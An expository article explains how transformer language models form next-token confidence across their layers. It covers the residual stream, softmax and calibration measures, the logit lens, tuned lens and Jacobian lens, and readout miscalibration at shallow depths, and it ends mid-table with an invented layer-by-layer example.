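# How Next-Token Confidence Forms Across the Layers of Transformer Language Models

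## How a transformer turns its final layer into a next-token probability

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next token a probability. Tokens are units of text such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A modern vocabulary has 50,000 or more tokens. To write a sentence, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

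A transformer computes its next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. Each layer revises a vector of numbers, and a short final computation turns the last version into probabilities. Researchers can also apply that final computation to the vector after an earlier layer, such as layer 20 or 40, to get a provisional prediction with its own most likely token and probability. Comparing these predictions from the first layer to the last shows how the model's confidence forms and helps locate the layer at which an answer settles. Engineers have also tried to use the predictions to flag errors and save computation. The method requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models with publicly downloadable weights and up to about 70 billion parameters.

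Everything starts from the ordinary case, though, in which the vector has gone through the whole stack.

### From a token to a list of scores

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last position. The model looks up the token "is" in a table and gets its embedding, a vector $h_0$ with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds to this vector twice. Its attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, such as the one that holds "France". Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes the position on its own. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation of layer $l$ in the Llama and Qwen models they study as

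$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream; its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. After $L$ layers the final hidden state is simply the embedding plus everything the sublayers have added:

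$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier output in this way.

Next comes normalization, which brings the vector to a standard scale. The traditional version is LayerNorm, which Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, give as

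$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h - \mu_h}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Most current models use RMSNorm instead, which leaves out the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

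$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

Under either version of the normalization, multiplying the whole hidden state by ten leaves the output practically unchanged, because only the vector's direction matters. If a component lengthens the vector without favouring any token, normalization therefore shrinks all the other components in proportion. This is one way the last layers can lower confidence.

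The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then gives each vocabulary token $v$ a score, called its logit. The logit is the dot product of the normalized final state with the token's column $w_v$ in the matrix, $z_v = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L) \cdot w_v$. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines logits this way but leaves the normalization implicit. The better the normalized state lines up with the column for "Paris", the higher the logit of "Paris".

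Since the state is a sum and the dot product is linear, we can split the logit into a sum too. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) does this for an RMSNorm model, where each term is one component's output times a common scaling factor times the output matrix. Layer 30, for example, might contribute 1.5 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.2 to that of "Lyon". But the scaling factor depends on the outputs of all the layers together, so deleting layer 30 would change the factor as well as the inputs of every layer above it. The layer's share of the logit therefore doesn't measure how much deleting it would weaken the prediction.

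### Which token leads, and by how much

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had just three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The first token's logit is 2 higher than the second's, so the first token is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, and adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

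Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order stays the same, but the top token leads by much less. Halving is the case $T = 2$ of dividing all logits by a positive number $T$, called the temperature. This division always preserves the order, and temperatures above 1 shrink the lead. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature never makes a single distribution less spread out. It also proves that, among all recalibrations that are linear in the logits, temperature is in effect the only one that never changes the top prediction. Which token leads and how strongly it leads are therefore separate properties of a prediction, and a network could in principle determine them at different depths.

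Lowering the temperature never increases the uncertainty of a single next-token distribution, but it can increase the uncertainty over whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which the slightly likelier first token is followed by one of two almost equally likely tokens, while the other first token has an almost certain continuation. Lowering the temperature at each step shifts probability towards the first token with the less certain continuation, and over part of the temperature range this increases the uncertainty about the pair.

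With a real vocabulary, the top few logits are also not enough to estimate the leading token's probability, because many unlikely tokens can together hold much of the total. Suppose we add 50,000 tokens to the first example, each with a logit of −6. Each is about 22,000 times less probable than the leading token, but their combined probability is higher, and the leading token's probability drops from 0.84 to 0.29.

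### Three measures of confidence

"Confidence" in this literature means how concentrated the distribution is, and researchers measure that in several ways. The simplest is the top probability, $p_{(1)} = \max_v p_v$. The margin is its lead over the runner-up, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, when all tokens are equally likely. Low entropy means high confidence. In the three-token example, halving the logits lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.63 and the margin from 0.73 to 0.40, and raises the entropy from 0.76 to 1.31 bits, so confidence falls by all three measures.

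Top probability, margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) and entropy can give different rankings of confidence. Suppose one distribution puts 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on three tokens, and another puts 0.50 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others. Their top probabilities are equal. The second is far more confident by margin (0.49 against 0.01) because its top token has no close rival, but the first is more confident by entropy (1.07 bits against 3.82) because nearly all its probability is on two tokens. A claim that confidence rises at some layer may therefore depend on which measure the researcher plotted.

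### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often predictions are correct, so unlike the three measures, it depends on the right answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time. For example, about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

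To estimate this from a finite sample, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here is an invented case with 200 predictions.

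| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07. Across all bins, average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.78. This gap is only 0.03 because underconfidence in the bottom bin partly cancels overconfidence in the top one. Binning reveals this cancellation between bins, but cannot reveal cancellation within a bin.

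A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. If the model had reported 0.78 for all 200 predictions, its ECE would be zero, but correct and wrong predictions would have the same score. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5.

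Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were typically overconfident, and that a single temperature, fitted on held-out data, corrected much of this without changing any prediction. Language models, by contrast, tend to be well calibrated on the next token after pretraining on plain text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this is expected. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, simply lowering that confidence would reduce its training loss, so training should already have made the adjustment.

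### Tokens, answers and what the model says about itself

A next-token probability is the probability the model gives to a single token, which differs from the probability that its answer is true. Asked for the capital of France, a model might put 0.60 on "Paris", 0.25 on "The" and 0.15 on "It", and go on to name Paris whichever it picks. The top probability is 0.60 although the answer is practically certain. Multiplying the token probabilities along one wording doesn't solve this, since ten tokens at 0.95 each come to about 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample many responses, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. On that measure, pretrained models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and letting the model reason step by step first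 each broke the calibration.

In multiple-choice tests the answer is a single letter, so a model's confidence in the next token is nearly the same as its confidence in the answer. This partly explains why layer-by-layer studies of calibration often use the format. But the model was still trained to predict the text people write, so if a popular myth usually completes a sentence, a model that predicts text well gives the myth a high probability.

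A token's probability also depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to four sets of questions and varied only the text before the answers. The answers' average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had elicited them, and the score's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

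Asking the model how sure it is gives another measure of confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether the stated number is just a readout of token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings. The ratings better predicted whether the model would give its answer or abstain, and they kept most of that ability after Kumaran removed what they shared with the token probabilities. This is evidence against a pure readout. Kim and Kang also found that the token score ranked answers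 better than stated confidence on average (0.76 against 0.70) when measured where the model produced the answer, but it did worse when measured after the question alone.

### Why a prediction can exist before the last layer

The running sum makes a transformer more likely than a deep network without one to hold something resembling its output before the final step. In a transformer with no layers, the unembedding acts directly on the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that the most such a model can learn is which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every transformer, however deep, has this direct path, so a crude prediction is possible before the first layer runs.

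For the layers in between, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adapt an argument from work on image networks. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss one would get by decoding hidden state $h$ on the spot, and $F_j$ the total that layer $j$ adds. To a first approximation,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ge i} \left\langle F_j(h_j), \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

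Training pushes the left side down, and each layer can contribute by making its addition point against the gradient, towards a state that already decodes to a better prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model, the cosine similarity between addition and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, though it never exceeded 0.05 in size. That is far more than chance would give in a space of eight million dimensions, but it also means that only a small part of each addition improves the immediate prediction. The rest may serve later layers or other positions, or have little effect.

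Some recent models no longer keep a plain sum. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them between layers with a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. This mixing preserves the copies' total, so the total is still a running sum, with a varying weight on each layer's output. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, departs further from a plain sum. It connects layers through attention residuals, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which each layer receives its own softmax-weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. This makes "the state after layer 40" ambiguous, because layers 41 and 60 work from different mixtures. The Llama, Qwen and Pythia models mentioned above all use the plain sum.

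Even when hidden states are a plain sum, the final unembedding may not be able to decode an intermediate one. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) argues that the unembedding could work on an early state because all layers share the coordinates of the embedding space, unlike the layers of the original residual image networks. But Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a small fraction of the available dimensions. A hidden state can therefore contain the answer in directions to which the unembedding gives almost no weight, and decoding it at that point would yield a poor or meaningless prediction.

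## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

The simplest way to read a prediction from the middle of a transformer, called the logit lens, is to act as if the remaining layers added nothing. It works well on some models but badly on others, so researchers developed a trained version, the tuned lens. Both give a full next-token distribution, and therefore a confidence, at every layer, but that confidence is harder to interpret than the model's final probability.

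### The logit lens

Let $h_l$ be the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $F_j$ the total that layer $j$ adds. Since the residual stream is a running sum, the model's final logits are

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}\Bigl(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j\Bigr) W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum over the later layers to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

A softmax turns these logits into the intermediate prediction. At $l = L$, the lens skips no layers, so it reproduces the model's output exactly. At $l = 0$, the lens decodes the bare embedding of the current token.

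The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, which applied it to GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues summarize the post as finding that the decoded distributions converge roughly monotonically to the final answer. The lens has stayed popular because it needs no training. Wang (2025) gives the same formula in *LogitLens4LLMs* and packages it for the newer Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models.

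Because normalization removes differences in length, a short early state can still produce large logits and a peaked distribution. It can line up strongly with the wrong token's column in $W_U$ and give a confident but wrong reading.

### Where the logit lens breaks down

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracts little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A modified version keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones in between:

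$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\bigr)\, W_U$$

This helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The lens also works poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these models, its top token is often the input token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the top token would be "is" rather than a candidate for the next word. A high probability on "is" at such a layer doesn't show how confident the model is in "Paris". This may happen because the input's embedding is part of the running sum and dominates the reading through many layers.

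Even where the readings look sensible, they can favour some tokens systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over all positions in a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and compared the two averages. An unbiased lens would give every token the same average probability as the final layer does. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

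$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the lens included the model's last layer. A 4-bit bias means that the lens's average distribution gives tokens about a sixteenth of their probability in the final output, on a geometric average weighted by the final output. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, though Pythia 12B is 75 times as large.

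Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two assumptions in the formula. The first is that the later layers' additions average out to about zero, so they can be set to zero. If they don't, the final normalization and unembedding receive states unlike those they received in training. The second is that layer 10 and the last layer store information along the same directions. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in basis, so a layer can store a concept along any direction that the layers reading it can use, and only the last layers have to align with $W_U$.

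The directions along which hidden states vary change with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They compared the covariance matrices, which describe these directions, at different layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 initially dominated the comparison. With these removed, the similarity between matrices fell smoothly as the number of layers between them grew. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers before it, which is a problem for a lens built on the final layer's coordinates.

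### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the two assumptions one at a time. The first correction replaces the zero with a learned constant vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{debiased}}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

Suppose, ignoring normalization for now, that the logit lens gives "the" a logit of 3 and "Paris" a logit of 2 after layer 20, and that the later layers lower the logit of "the" by 4 on every prompt. The logit lens ranks "the" first at layer 20, although "Paris" would finish with the higher logit if the later layers changed nothing else. Adding a constant offset of −4 to the logit of "the" corrects this error, because the later layers lower it by the same amount on every prompt.

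No constant can correct a change of direction, though. If layer 20 stores evidence for "Paris" along a direction that $W_U$ associates with "banana", and a later layer moves it, the lens must move it too. The second correction is therefore a learned matrix $A_l$, which maps the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the final layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

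A matrix followed by an offset is an affine map; Belrose and colleagues call each layer's pair a translator. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only the translators, so that the reading matches the model's own final distribution $p$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\bigr) \bigr]$$

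Training a translator to match the model's own output, rather than to predict the true next token, avoids rewarding it for learning facts about language that the model lacks.

Training starts from the identity map, where the tuned lens equals the logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Training takes little compute partly because every layer reuses the model's unembedding. With hidden states of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 50,000, a translator's matrix has about 17 million numbers, compared with about 205 million for a separate unembedding.

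Belrose and colleagues evaluated the readings by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on the true next token. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer they plotted, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It also had lower perplexity on BLOOM 560M, whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer. The tuned lens was also much less biased than the logit lens.

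Translators usually work only modestly worse on neighbouring layers. In Pythia 12B, using one layer's translator on another worsened predictions more when the two layers' covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), so the drift that makes the logit lens less accurate also limits how far from its own layer a translator works. Translators also work on fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning seems to leave the coordinates mostly unchanged. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. On web-style text, the divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a dataset of assistant conversations the difference was not significant.

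How much the tuned lens helps depends on the model and the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reran a layer-by-layer analysis of yes/no questions with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens, and the results changed little, though the test used a single random seed and 100 prompts. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to positions that hold parts of an image, in four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. Compared with the logit lens, it raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and lowered it in the other three. In the pairing of OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, it did better in early layers but 31 to 44 points worse at layers 24 to 31. Next-token prediction may be the wrong target for image positions.

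### What a reading means

Suppose a lens at layer 20 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. This result supports four separate claims to very different degrees: that the hidden state contains information about Paris, that a simple map can decode this information, that the rest of the model uses it, and that the model "believes" at layer 20 that "Paris" probably comes next.

Information is present in a hidden state if any function, however complex, could recover it. Decodability is narrower because it depends on a specific decoder. The logit lens applies one normalization and one matrix, and the tuned lens applies an affine map before them. A successful reading that varies with the prompt supports both presence and decodability, while a failed reading shows only that the lens used cannot decode the information. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the open model Minerva-7B for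 suppressed tokens, which are readable inside the model but missing from its answer. At 61 to 94% of the model's depth, the logit lens found such a token on 21 prompts and another lens, the Jacobian lens, found one on 25, so the logit lens missed information that was present on at least four prompts. The sample is small, but the Jacobian lens found suppressed tokens on more prompts at every range of depths.

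A reading alone cannot establish whether the model uses the information, because that is a causal question. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a top token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and it used that grammatical fact to predict "unacceptable", but the words "adjective" and "adj" did not appear among the top readings at any position. They appeared at three positions when the model used the same fact to answer a question, placed before the same passage, that asked for the part of speech.

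To test use, one has to change the hidden state and watch the output. Belrose and colleagues designed such a test, causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions that matter most to the lens and asks whether they matter to the model too. It erases a direction $v$ by replacing the state's component along $v$ with its average over the dataset. An average is safer than zero here, because a component that is always large and positive may act as a constant on which the network depends. The influence of $v$ on a readout $f$ is how far the erasure $r$ moves its output distribution:

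$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\bigr)\bigr]$$

The procedure searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, though even directions with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output slightly, by at least 0.002 bits.

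A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model but push them towards different tokens. So Belrose and colleagues also replaced the values along the top ten directions in Pythia 160M with values from other prompts, and compared how the lens's distribution and the final distribution changed. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Together, these tests are decent evidence that the tuned lens relies on features the model also uses. But they were run on small models, and they don't show whether the model has already turned those features into a prediction by the layer where the lens is applied.

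The claim about belief is the weakest. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because anyone who knew the direction could bet against the agent and win. The logit lens fails this standard badly. If we know that it underrates certain tokens at layer 10, we can predict that their probabilities will rise by the last layer, whatever the text.

The tuned lens removes most of that bias, but its probabilities have a peculiar meaning of their own. If the translator could be any function of the hidden state, the training loss would be lowest when the reading equals the average final distribution over all cases that share that state:

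$$q(h_l) = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid h_l\,]$$

Suppose ten contexts have the same state at layer 10. Later layers bring in different information from earlier positions, so the model ends up almost certain of "Paris" in six contexts and almost certain of "Lyon" in the other four. The training most rewards a reading of 0.6 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "Lyon", although the model is never undecided at the end. An affine map only approximates this reading. The 0.6 is a forecast of the final output from one vector, and part of its uncertainty is about what the later layers will compute.

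### Can a trained lens anticipate later layers?

If the tuned lens forecasts the output, it may also perform some of the later layers' computation. Suppose that by layer 12 a model has identified the planet in a question, Mars, and the requested property, colour, but doesn't retrieve "red" until layer 25. A translator trained on enough text can learn that states like the one at layer 12 tend to lead to the output "red". The lens would then show "red" thirteen layers before the model computes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this among the method's limitations.

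Gurnee and colleagues tested for this on Claude models, with layers renumbered from 0 to 100. For comparison they used the Jacobian lens, which also applies a matrix to the hidden state but doesn't train it to match the output. Its matrix is the average effect that a small change at layer $l$ and position $t$ has on final hidden states at the same and later positions $t'$:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\, W_U\bigr)$$

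When $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. On a prompt that required two steps, the Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens produced "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall, recovering almost nothing on two of the sets. In those two, the next token at the tested positions was a full stop or a line break, so there was little reason to expect a lens trained to predict the next token to show the concept. The tuned lens still matched the final next-token distribution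 best of the three at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst. These results therefore don't rule out the tuned lens for studying next-token confidence, but they mean it may first show the answer well before the layer that computes it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in the first third of the network, the translator's matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the offset $b_l$. Since $b_l$ is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's advantage at these depths reflects which tokens the model favours in general. Lower perplexity in early layers is therefore weak evidence that a prediction about this text has begun to form. Comparing the tuned lens with an offset-only version would show how much of the gain depends on the prompt.

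In contrast, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that a lens trained on the model's own output cannot learn more than the model has computed. The study tested Qwen 3.5 9B and two Gemma 4 models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process simple enough that one can calculate the correct next-token probabilities. Tuned-lens readings at early to middle layers were closer to the correct probabilities than the final output was. If the lens had only been anticipating the output, its readings should have approached that output, including its errors. The paper concludes that a near-optimal prediction already exists at those layers, and suggests that habits learned from ordinary text then pull the output away from it.

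This is good evidence that the intermediate readings contain more than a copy of the final answer, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Training on the output guarantees that the lens learns nothing beyond what the whole model computes, but the first twelve layers may not have computed it yet, as the example of Mars shows. Part of the improvement could also come from averaging. If the final outputs scatter around the correct probabilities for reasons that can't be detected at layer 12, the training loss rewards the lens for predicting their average, which will usually be closer to the correct probabilities than any one output.

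*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which the choice of lens changes how early a prediction seems to form. A model continues the line about the best of times with "worst". The logit lens shows the components involved only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens shows them from layer 3, where one unit already promotes "worst", and it decodes a unit at layer 5 as "opposite". The paper favors the earlier layer. The reading "opposite" supports this, since a lens that simply predicted the final answer would have shown "worst" there too. But the example is a single, very famous sentence, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) correctly warns that such readings do not by themselves identify the layers that compute a prediction. Identifying those layers requires an intervention such as activation patching, which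 copies a hidden state from one prompt's run into another's.

### Why intermediate confidence is distorted

Even when a lens finds the right token, the probability it assigns may be inaccurate. During ordinary training, the final normalization and the unembedding receive hidden states only from the last layer. The loss therefore corrects overconfidence only at that layer, and training does not calibrate probabilities read from intermediate layers.

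Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured the distortion in *Beyond Depth Truncation*. They started from a common experiment in which researchers run only the first $k$ layers of a model, apply the final normalization and unembedding, and plot the loss against $k$. In an ordinary transformer, this is the same as applying the logit lens at layer $k$. Researchers usually attribute the whole rise in loss to the missing layers' computation. Dau and colleagues argue that some of it comes from readout miscalibration, meaning that the output head is reading states it was not trained on.

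Their Depth Control Protocol separates these causes. The part that applies to any transformer fits a single temperature $T_k$ at each depth, choosing the value that gives the lowest loss on held-out text. A fitted temperature above 1 means that the raw reading was overconfident. Let $Q(k)$ be the loss with $k$ layers and $Q^T(k)$ the loss after refitting. The share of the apparent effect of depth that is due to miscalibration is

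$$1 - \frac{Q^T(k) - Q^T(L)}{Q(k) - Q(L)}$$

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an ordinary transformer with 28 layers, the fitted temperature on general text was 1.03 with all layers, so the full model was already well calibrated. With only the first 4 layers, it was 1.91, which would lower the top probability in the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 1 from 0.84 to 0.64. Miscalibration accounted for 16.5% of the apparent effect of depth. The other 83.5% remained after the correction, so the four-layer predictions are worse mostly because they contain less information about the next token.

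The share varies widely with the text. On mathematical text, the same model had a fitted temperature of 1.12 at full depth, and Dau and colleagues report a share of 8.0% in one place and 3.3% in another. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share on general text was 28.9%, but they treat this figure as secondary evidence because that model needed a temperature of 1.29 even at full depth. Their conclusion says that pruning layers from standard transformers produces no such artifact, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 16.5%. The effect probably exists in ordinary transformers and is moderate, but results from two small models aren't enough to determine its size.

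Most of the paper concerns depth-recurrent models, which apply the same few layers several times, so their depth can vary without removing any weights. In Sona, a 543-million-parameter model that Dau and colleagues trained with a fixed eight applications, refitting the temperature shrank the gap between one application and eight from 1.43 to 1.06 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a miscalibration share of 25.6%. Huginn-0125, a public 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with varying numbers of repetitions, had a share of −0.6%, and its fitted temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 throughout. The protocol also includes a control that repeats one step to keep the number of applications fixed, but this makes sense only when layers share weights. In Qwen2.5-Math, repeating layer 14 in place of the later layers raised perplexity from about 13,000 to 3.7 million.

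An experiment on Sona gives the best evidence for the cause. Dau and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint for 1,000 steps while varying the number of applications, so that the output head was trained on states from every depth. The share fell from 29.9% to 5.1%, compared with 27.3% after the same amount of extra training at a fixed depth. Training at many depths therefore repairs the readout, at least in this model, although it raised the loss at full depth from 1.44 to 1.58. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for ordinary transformers, but they make the explanation for the Qwen result more credible, since ordinary transformers also train their output head at a single depth.

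*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found a similar split between ranking and confidence outside language models, in models that make predictions from tables of data. From the middle layers on, the original output head ranked cases as well as heads trained specially for each layer. But it had much lower balanced accuracy, which depends on where the probabilities fall relative to a threshold.

For a model that is already trained, one can refit the temperature at each depth on held-out text before comparing confidence across layers. This requires one number per layer, and the difference between general and mathematical text suggests fitting it on the kind of text being studied. *SpecBound* (2026), a method for faster text generation, uses a rougher version in which the temperature starts above 1 in the first layer and falls linearly to 1 in the last, which reduces false confidence in shallow layers.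 Fitted temperatures may not fall linearly. In Sona, they stayed near 1.5 at one, two and four applications and dropped to about 1 only at the full eight.

Temperature scaling does not change the order of the tokens, so it cannot correct a lens that returns the input token or systematically favours certain words. For this reason, Dau and colleagues call their shares lower bounds. The tuned lens can correct some of these errors, and its loss also penalizes overconfidence, but it is trained to match the model's final distribution. If the final layer is overconfident, a well-trained tuned lens will tend to be overconfident too.

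## How the predicted token emerges and gains probability across layers

Applying a lens at every layer during a single run of the model gives a series of intermediate predictions, called the prediction trajectory. When a researcher writes that the answer "appears" at layer 20, this can mean that the final token enters the top ranks there, that it becomes the top prediction and stays there, or that its probability stops rising. These events can happen many layers apart. Here is an invented trajectory for "The capital of France is" in a model with 12 layers.

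| After layer | Top token | Rank of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the | 900 | under 0.001 |
| 4 | a | 40 | 0.003 |
| 5 | the | 8 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Paris | 1 | 0.21 |
| 7 | Lyon | 2 | 0.24 |
| 8 | Paris | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | Paris | 1 | 0.58 |
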